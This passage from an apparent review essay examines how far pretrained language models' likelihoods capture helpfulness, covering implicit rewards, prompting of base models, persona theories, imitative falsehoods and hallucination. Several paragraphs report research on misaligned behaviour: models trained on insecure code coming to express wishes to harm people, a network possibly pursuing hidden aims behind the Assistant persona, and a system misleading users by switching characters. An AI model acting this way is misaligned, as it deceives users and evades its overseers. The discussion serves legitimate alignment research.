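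The theorem's derivation gives all token rewards equal weight, but the scores used in the tests gave later tokens less. On RM-Bench, each token's weight was 0.93 times the one before, down to a minimum of 0.03. On Multifaceted-Bench, the other preference test whose settings are described, the factor was 0.95 with no minimum, so the first 14 tokens carried more than half of the total weight. Li and colleagues justify this weighting by noting that earlier tokens influence later ones.

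The discount reduces the penalty for length. In the example above, a factor of 0.95 shrinks the gap between the error and the explanation from 33 to about 7, counting only the log-probabilities. But it also stops the intermediate values $V(s_t)$ from cancelling, so they now affect which reply scores higher. Likelihood training doesn't determine these values, because adding the same constant to all the logits in a state changes $V(s_t)$ but leaves every probability the same. The measured accuracy is therefore that of a related score, which the proof does not cover.

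Another test used pairs of replies from four domains and gave the model a different system prompt for each domain. With the prompt for academic users, the reply suited to academia got the higher reward 76.89% of the time. With the prompt for entertainment, that reply did so only 30.41% of the time. Li and colleagues present this as a strength, since users could steer the reward towards their own values. It also means that the model has no single reward, because conditioning on a different kind of reader or author changes which replies are likely, and therefore the reward.

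Only the last experiment has results for a model without assistant training. Li and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gain was largest on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and smallest on AIME 2024, from 19.0% to 20.4%. In the published example, the original model's answer turned into Python code and nonsense, while the fine-tuned model gave a short, clear solution.

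This is a real improvement without any human labels or answer key. The model may have already given correct, orderly solutions a fairly high probability, and training on likelihood made it produce them more consistently. That would work wherever the model's most common answer is right. However, the benchmarks measure only whether answers to mathematics problems are correct, not whether the reward favours honesty or harmlessness. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for text that fits its learned patterns but is false or socially harmful. They suggest occasional corrections from humans or fixed rules, which would bring back part of the outside signal the method was meant to replace.

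Different base models also have different patterns to reinforce. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats differences between the log-probabilities of Llama and Gemma base models as implicit rewards. These rewards show systematic differences in values, and the same differences appear in reward models that developers later built on the two families. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. So pretrained likelihoods do reflect something like values, which can persist through later training. But these values differ between the two companies' models, and we can't determine from likelihoods alone which are closer to what users want.

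### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

A larger corpus or a better model would not fix this. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that an observer knows a person's policy perfectly, and so can predict everything they will do. They then ask whether the observer can work out what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$. They prove that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

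A person who repeats a popular error online may want to tell the truth but be misinformed. He may instead want to spread the error and be good at it. Or he may want to tell the truth but always do the opposite of what would serve his aims. All three explanations predict the same post, but they imply very different ways for a system to help him.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual reason for dismissing the silly accounts, that they are needlessly complicated, doesn't work if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. If $(p,R)$ explains the behaviour, so does $(-p,-R)$, with both signs reversed, and describing it takes only a few more symbols. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

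Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are useless. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else with a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The endogenous reward looks a lot like a noisy version of this, because it gives text a high score for being what people would write.

A sensible account of a person has to include more detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Separating the preference from the bias requires knowing how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that this extra detail makes the sensible account more complex than the useless ones, but only as an informal conjecture. The proof about reversed signs also assumes a programming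 language in which reversing a sign is easy to express, which is hard to object to.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorems. In his "easy" version of the problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Even then, he thinks, finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants is still a wide open problem. "A perfectly accurate model will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther," he writes. To do better than the person, a system needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predicting the behaviour more accurately doesn't identify them. Christiano accepts that a simple model of error can be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be for designing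 a city or running a company.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly infer each other's wishes and usually agree. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone could not have taught them. A web corpus is full of sentences that express such assumptions, including apologies, complaints and advice. A text model can learn to predict these sentences, so it may well be able to predict what most people would call a mistake. But somebody still has to decide that those sentences, rather than the mistakes themselves, should guide the system. People's statements about their own values are also an imperfect guide, since they can change with the order of the questions.

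This is a much smaller obstacle for a developer who wants a useful assistant than for a philosopher. The developer can assume that a labeller who prefers one reply to another is usually right, and train on the labeller's choices. This assumption may be wrong in some cases, but it rules out most of the absurd explanations.

### Likelihoods trained on preferences

Once a developer has comparisons, it's possible to put them into the likelihoods themselves. An implicit reward model scores a reply by how much its probability has risen above that in a reference model, usually the one that training started from:

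$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. An explicit reward model has an extra output that computes the score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and reply. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. Their implicit models therefore had a signal about what people want, which the endogenous reward of a base model lacks.

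Razin and colleagues first used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a general collection of chat preferences. On new examples from the same collection, the explicit models picked the better reply 75.2% of the time and the implicit ones 64.6%. When the replies were paraphrased or translated, the figures fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit models did better, 72.0% against 62.1%, so the paper's title is somewhat too harsh. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal to future work.

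A simpler experiment isolates the problem with paraphrases. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, and marked the ones that agreed as better. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the replies were reworded without changing their meaning, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, which means training had pushed the scores of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

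This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. Raising the probability of one way to express agreement lowers the probability of other tokens at the same point, including those that begin another way of agreeing. Different wordings of the same good answer therefore compete for probability, as the wordings of the correct explanation did in the earlier example. Removing the reference model from the formula didn't explain the gap.

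Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do badly because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit ones, but generated no correct routes.

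The explicit models could handle paraphrases because the network's internal representations already grouped replies by meaning. Two of the four language models in the agreement experiment were base models, and in these, a boundary drawn using only the original replies ordered the paraphrased ones correctly about 97% of the time. Likelihood training had therefore already separated agreement from disagreement inside the network, and the preference labels indicated which one people wanted.

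## How helpful is a pretrained model that is only prompted?

A prompt can partly replace preference labels. Tests of prompted base models therefore show how much helpfulness pretraining provides, as long as we account for what the prompt adds.

### Fourteen conversations in front of the question

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested prompting on Anthropic's base models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. The team put this "HHH prompt" (for helpful, honest and harmless) before the user's message and had the model write the assistant's reply. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

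The first test used about 200 pairs of replies and measured how often the model scored the better reply higher. Plain likelihood would have penalised long replies, as it did with the endogenous reward, so Askell and colleagues used

$$I(a,q)=\log\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a)}$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ the reply. This measures how much the question raises the reply's probability. Suppose a long, correct explanation has a log-probability of −45 after the question and −80 without it, while a short error has −12 and −20. The explanation wins by 35 to 8, although it is far less likely.

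Larger models did better on these pairs, and performance improved more with size when the models were given the prompt. The prompt helped even with harmlessness, which its conversations never demonstrate. The models scored best on honesty. Askell and colleagues found this ironic, because the same models made things up when people talked to them, but picking the better of two replies is evidently easier than writing a good one.

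They also had the models continue 1,000 passages from a collection of web text, half of them toxic, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. Adding the prompt reduced toxicity, and on the toxic passages the reduction was greatest for the largest models. Larger models were better at continuing whatever text they were given, so the effect of scale on safety depended on that text.

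Crowdworkers then made about 6,000 comparisons between replies from different models. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, which Askell and colleagues attribute to hurried raters. All the models in this test had some version of the prompt, because an unprompted one would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. The comparisons therefore show which prompted models the raters preferred, but not how often any of them was helpful.

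Training can also build the effect of a prompt into a model's parameters. Askell and colleagues call this context distillation. They train a copy of the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gives with it. This needs no reward, and raters preferred the prompted original to the copy only about 53% of the time.

Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have significant limits. They worried that it might only teach a model to imitate a blend of its training data. For example, the model might imitate an expert who seems honest, and so imply that it can book a flight when it can't. An honest assistant has to describe its own abilities, and text by human authors doesn't describe them.

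### Examples written like ChatGPT's answers

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) compared the base version of Llama-2-13B with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4 judged their responses to 300 prompts. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons when given only the request, and 78.4% when first shown about nine questions with answers, chosen for their similarity to the request. With randomly chosen examples, it won 62.9%. Meta's own chat version of the same model won 84.1%.

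The samples behind these averages varied a lot. When Han asked the prompted model for a brutal, sweary roast, it politely declined in one sample and told the user he was stupid in another. He suspects the examples in the prompt caused this, since they included refusals of some rude requests as well as ordinary answers.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted pretrained models with only three fixed examples and a short description of the assistant, about 1,000 tokens in total. They call this method URIAL. Each example answer rephrases the question in a friendly way, usually gives a numbered list, and ends with a summary. In one example, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives.

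GPT-4 rated the replies to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT rated the safety of replies to 200 harmful ones. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template and 4.33 with the URIAL prompt, while Meta's chat version averaged 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their official tuned versions did, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B.

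The safety scores with the bare template are more informative about pretraining. Llama-2-70B was clearly more helpful than Llama-2-7B, a model one tenth its size (3.70 against 3.05), but it was no better at declining harmful requests (1.50 against 1.57 for safety). URIAL raised the 70B model's safety score to 4.96 with a prompt that showed an assistant who cared about harm.

GPT-4's ratings may favour URIAL somewhat, because two of the five qualities it rated were clarity and engagement, and Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's examples to be clear and engaging. However, they also had people check GPT-4's pairwise comparisons, and people agreed with them 87.8% of the time.

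### How much of a reply does tuning change?

Lin and colleagues also measured how tuning affects a model's choice of each token. They had a tuned model write a reply, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. Over 1,000 prompts, Llama-2-7B ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were words like "Hello", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were usually the base model's first choice too.

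This is good evidence that the facts in the replies came from pretraining. It's weaker evidence that tuning has little effect, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written. By these figures, the base model would have preferred a different token in about 45 places in a 200-token reply, any of which could have led to a different reply. The differences were largest near the start, where a model begins either to answer the request or to write another one like it. "Cannot" may count as a matter of style, but it can determine whether a model refuses someone who asks for help with a poisoning.

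### Harder tests and newer base models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on MT-Bench, an established test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10. They used nine base models, including GPT-4's, to which OpenAI had given them access. The results for five of them were:

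| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first reply for only two of the nine models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, and on the second reply for none. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned version's first-reply score rose by 1.59 points and the prompted base model's by 0.10. Either Meta's tuning had improved much more than its pretraining, or three examples brought out less of what the newer base model could do.

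The second replies are weak partly because each example in URIAL's prompt ends after one answer. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the second reply from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, still a point below the tuned model's score.

When Zhao and colleagues added more high-quality examples from a curated collection, scores levelled off after 10 to 30. They did better by searching for the few examples that raised the score most. With six examples in total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 7.81 on the first reply, against 8.27 for the tuned version. But the search optimised the MT-Bench score itself, so this figure probably overstates how well the same prompt would do elsewhere. When they fine-tuned on the same examples instead, first replies were about as good as with prompting, provided the examples were of high quality, and second replies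 were clearly better.

URIAL succeeded partly because Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. Under these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first reply with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model produced much worse text when they sampled from its full distribution, while the tuned model did about equally well under every setting. The base model's most likely reply was often decent, but its distribution also contained many bad replies, and tuning had removed most of them.

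Zhao and colleagues then tested which parts of the examples mattered. Showing Llama-3.1-8B only the three questions, without answers, lowered its score from 6.25 to 4.48, perhaps because the prompt then looks like a list of questions to be continued. Showing only the answers raised the score to 6.83, close to the 6.95 from the full prompt. Pairing each answer with the wrong question gave 5.69. The examples helped mainly by showing what a good answer looks like, though mismatched pairs could still mislead the model.

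### Does tuning add anything new?

A low score for a prompted model might only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) therefore asked whether any prompt could get a base model to write what its tuned version writes. They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on open-ended questions, such as why parrots can talk.

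They drew five replies from the base model and measured how many word stems the closest one shared with a reply from the tuned model. For comparison, they also measured the overlap between the tuned model's own replies. The best prompt contained three examples written by the tuned model and a short summary of its answer to the current question. With this prompt, the closest base reply overlapped with the tuned reply by 0.33 on 50 questions from web forums, and the tuned model's replies overlapped with each other by 0.34. On 434 controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

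Lake and colleagues conclude that current tuning methods "capture but do not extend" the useful, assistant-like part of what base models do. For example, when asked what to take for a cold, the base model might recommend acetaminophen, advise rest and a hot bath, or print a list of doses in computer code. The tuned model gave one long answer that included the useful suggestions and left out the code. Tuned replies varied less between samples, but the information they left out was mostly unhelpful.

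The experiment shows that a 7-billion-parameter base model can write such replies, but not that it would do so unaided. The model was given a summary of what to say, which someone without the tuned model couldn't have supplied. The result also reflects only the best of five replies. When the base model was given URIAL's ordinary examples and no summary, GPT-4 rated its helpfulness on the controversial questions at 4.00, against 4.78 for the chat version. The tasks did not include coding, which Lin and colleagues list with mathematics and interactive agents as areas where tuning may still be necessary.

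### A format or a character

The usual explanation for these results is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and getting a surprisingly good assistant. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use with users. The token comparison and Lake and colleagues' imitation experiment both fit this well. The falling safety of unprompted models fits less well, because refusing harmful requests seems to involve more than format.

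According to Anthropic's persona selection model, from February 2026, tuning also draws on what pretraining has taught, but does so by selecting a character. A base model can simulate many characters, human or machine, and post-training picks out and refines one, "the Assistant", whose traits largely explain how the product behaves. On this account, prompting and fine-tuning have similar effects because both provide evidence about who is speaking. This would explain why 14 conversations made Askell and colleagues' models less harmful even though none contained a refusal, since a speaker as polite and conscientious as the one in those conversations would probably also decline to help with a crime.

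The two accounts differ most in what they imply about narrow training. Anthropic cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to write insecure code for ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people. We would expect this if training changes a model's character rather than only the format of its answers, because someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the user openly asks for insecure code, presumably because complying is then not a sign of malice.

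Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grows stronger when such training goes wrong and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how badly the model behaved. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction was already present in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

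This is fairly strong evidence that assistants reuse characters from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the account is complete. One Claude model, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no and then corrected itself. People seldom do this, but Anthropic's best guess is that the model was trying and failing to play a consistent character. Almost any odd behaviour could be explained this way, which makes the account hard to refute. Some things in tuned models also appear to be new, including a small share of internal features (under 1% in one study) that often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions.

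### Is there anyone behind the Assistant?

Anthropic leaves open whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from this character. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves those aims. At the other, it works like a neutral simulator, and any aims belong to the characters it simulates. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

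Anthropic illustrates the middle case with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If a developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Games come up. The system would then mislead users although neither character lies, and studying Alice's honesty would not reveal this.

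The evidence so far is mixed. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued them as part of a data file, much as a base model might. If the network had strong aims of its own, one might expect them to appear in outputs like this, but they usually don't.

In another test, the user's message said Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a task it tends to prefer if a coin came up heads, and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message ended just before the result. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model mostly stayed near 50%. So post-training changed the model's predictions of what the user, not the Assistant, would report. The test doesn't show whether the network may have acquired preferences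 or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it simulates.

Anthropic expects that much more post-training would give a model more chances to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any character. Its impression is that the persona account remained as useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but it offers no measurement of this.

### How much intent the prompts contained

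None of the successful prompts meets the condition of no selection, and most also bring in the results of reward-based fine-tuning. The base models were not rewarded for pleasing people, but they copied example answers in a style that such rewards had shaped. Han's examples came from ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues modelled theirs on the lists that ChatGPT often produces, a tendency they attribute to its reward model. Lake and colleagues took theirs from the tuned model they wanted to match.

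The training text can have the same problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that the training data of newer base models such as Llama or Mistral includes output from other language models. It considers OpenAI's older davinci-002 free of such output. A base model trained on thousands of chatbot transcripts may answer helpfully because it copies the helpful answers in them, many of which came from models trained with human feedback. Anthropic also notes that text about earlier chatbots seems to affect the characters that current assistants play.

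The 2021 experiment is still valuable because Askell and colleagues trained and prompted their models before ChatGPT existed. The models took the role of a helpful assistant anyway, and larger models did this better, so training on transcripts from assistants like ChatGPT can't have been essential.

### Base models that have never read about a chatbot

Some researchers have trained models on much older text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on books, court proceedings and parliamentary debates from 1700 to 1913. Luo and colleagues asked both models whether they knew of various historical events and, if so, what had happened and when. They used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a recent Google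 model, to judge the answers.

When asked about events from before its cutoff, TypewriterLM's base version gave correct information that wasn't in the question 6.1% of the time, and talkie's base version did so 8.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples raised TypewriterLM's rate to 20.5%. That few examples are unlikely to have taught it some eighty more events, so the base model probably contained much of this knowledge and didn't use it to answer. But when the judge also required the right year, the rate rose only from 0.9% to 3.6%, and some of the increase to 20.5% may have come from the tuned model's tendency to elaborate.

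Talkie improved far more, to 53.3%, or 34.5% with the year. According to the model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its developers first fine-tuned it on material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, then trained it further using a language model as a judge. Modern preferences therefore helped shape the tuned version, but not the base version. TypewriterLM's tuning was stricter, since its answers could use only words from the historical source and a short list of function words, but Claude Opus wrote the questions.

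These results support part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a little tuning brought out knowledge the models already had. They also suggest that a direct question rarely gets an answer from a base model whose training text contains no examples of assistants. But some of the failures must be due to missing knowledge. On grade-school science questions, TypewriterLM's base version scored 43.3% and talkie's 55.8%, while a modern base model with 4 billion parameters scored 77.4%.

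Collections of old text can also contain newer material. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series that a library had catalogued under the year the series began. Such errors are unlikely to have added any chatbot transcripts to the training data. The talkie developers have also released a modern base model with the same architecture and amount of training computation as talkie. Giving both models the same example conversations would show how much of a base model's helpfulness comes from having read about assistants.

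## When is the likely text not the helpful text?

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts that answer the same health question, and 600 of them repeat a popular error. A model that matches this distribution perfectly makes the error in 60% of its samples. If the developer sets it to always output the most likely answer, it makes the error every time. The same setting would have eliminated the error in the earlier example, because only 30% of writers there were wrong.

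More text of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the 60% estimate more precise. A sample of 1,000 texts gives the share of errors to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 gives it to within about 0.3.

Language models also produce false or useless text because they are not capable enough, and those failures should become less common as models improve. To predict which failures will remain, we need to know how much the training objective contributes to them. Its contribution differs between common misconceptions, buggy code and invented facts.

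### Misconceptions that grow with the model

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. A model that had learned its corpus better should produce more of these falsehoods. GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 is a different kind of mistake, because a model that had learned multiplication better would avoid it.

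They tested four sizes of GPT-3 and judged the answers themselves:

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A person with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time.

An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so even "I have no comment" counted. This explains most of the small models' advantage. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did, but the share that were informative and false rose from 58.5% to 79.4%. Larger models gave a definite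 answer more often, and it was usually the popular one.

The selection of questions could have exaggerated the trend, because Lin, Hilton and Evans had dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But truthfulness also fell with size on the 380 questions they hadn't filtered this way, and in another family of models that had played no part in the filtering, where it fell from 43.6% to 26.8%. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This pattern of answers is good evidence that the misconceptions caused the failures, even without a count of claims in the training text.

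Some later models broke the trend. On a multiple-choice version of the test, scores rose again at the largest sizes for InstructGPT, for Gopher (a DeepMind model with more heavily filtered training data) and for the Anthropic model trained to behave as if it had been given the prompt about a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Without that prompt, Anthropic's model still got worse with size. So truthfulness improved when developers changed the text or the training signal, as we would expect if the objective was at fault.

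*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, while base models may still repeat errors from their training data. Running the original questions on a 2026 base model would show little, because they have been public for five years, so the model may have been trained on the answers.

### Bad code after bad code

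A user's own mistakes can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a group of GPT models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. The team wrote solutions to 30 programming problems, each with a subtle bug such as an off-by-one count. They then gave Codex a new problem, preceded by three problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no solved problems.

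Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Its code improved only a little when the prompt included a comment asking for correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of writing.

Good prediction would produce this pattern. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 40%. With no other information, the next function has a bug with probability 22.5%. If the previous three functions are correct, the author is more likely to be careful, and the probability falls to 12%. If all three have bugs, the author is almost certainly careless, and it rises to nearly 40%. A small model that can't detect subtle bugs would miss this evidence, so the gap should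 widen as models improve.

The Codex team used the experiment to distinguish misalignment from incompetence. They called a model misaligned if the user would prefer a different output and the model can both produce it and recognise when the user wants it. The prompts with correct solutions showed that Codex could write better code. The team didn't test whether it could recognise what the user wanted, but assumed that it could easily learn to detect the instruction. They also thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts were simply unfamiliar to the model, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had picked common kinds of bug.

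Newer models have related problems. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 546 real bugs from Java projects by giving them the code before each bug and having them write the next line. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with reward-based fine-tuning, wrote exactly the corrected line 13.9% of the time and exactly the original bug 11.9% of the time. On normal code, it wrote exactly the right line 29.9% of the time.

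Lines where a programmer once made a mistake are probably harder than average, which could explain the lower accuracy. It's less clear why the models' mistakes so often matched the programmer's. Across the seven models in the main experiment, 44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones. Models may have memorised some of these, and others may be coincidences, as when a line has only two plausible variables. But on bugs from late 2021 to 2023, which are less likely to be in the training data, GPT-4o's lines still resembled the buggy version about as often as the correct one.

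The objective doesn't explain all of this. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared what code models generate with what they had seen in training. The models had encountered fewer bugs than fixes overall, so copying the overall frequencies would have favoured the fixes, yet they generated the buggy versions substantially more often. The difference appeared in every category and was greatest for code where only the bug was in the training data. Another measure, the lowest probability given to any token in a version, consistently favoured the fixed code, so the models had some information about which version was better that ordinary generation didn't use.

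*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) updates the Codex design for agents that explore a whole repository before they write. It compares repositories that differ only in whether the related code is secure. It also cites earlier findings that telling a model to ignore defective code helps only partly. Developers often want new code to follow the patterns in the old code, so an agent has to work out which patterns are deliberate. It wouldn't need to do this just to predict what comes next in the repository.

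### Facts that appear only once

A model can also write falsehoods that nobody has written before. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It's useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program writes such sentences about named people from scratch, nearly all of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary because no rule would let a model work out the ones it hasn't read.

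They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often, on average, in real text. They prove that the share of a model's statements that are false is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some smaller terms that are negligible when there is a lot of data and far more false alternatives than true ones.

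Suppose a corpus contains 10 million statements of people's birthdays, and 2 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of any further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore also give birthdays it has never read. It can only guess these, and 364 of 365 dates are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

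Kalai and colleagues proved a version in 2025 that allows for prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. With this much data and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 15%, because the smaller terms still matter. With only 10,000 examples, it guarantees no minimum error rate.

Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. If the model puts too much total probability on the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down reduces the loss, so training tends to correct the error. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less calibrated after reinforcement learning.

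Enough data could in principle prevent a model from inventing facts, but no amount of data removes the popular error. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which exactly matched the distribution of error-free text would make no errors. Such a model could give everyone's birthday, but learning them all would take a prohibitive amount of data. Models invent facts because their data is limited and their training objective discourages answering "I don't know". A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never invents anything, but it predicts text badly, because people who write about someone's birthday usually know the date. A language model trained on their text learns to state a date confidently even when it hasn't learned the right one.

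Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the rate of false statements could stay well below 100% without violating the theory's bound.

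They then made models overconfident on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5%. This made the models match the distribution of text less well, which reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. In fine-tuned language models, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups.

Many famous hallucinations need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references or get arithmetic wrong, because references to published articles usually appear many times in a corpus and arithmetic follows rules. These mistakes probably reflect weak models. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

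As *Innovation* (2026) notes, the theory also counts a statement as a fact if the distribution of documents includes it, whether or not it is true. The popular error in the health example would therefore be a fact. If a model trained on Wikipedia states a correct discovery that isn't in Wikipedia, that counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala assume that everything in the training text is true, and the bound is about truth only under that assumption.

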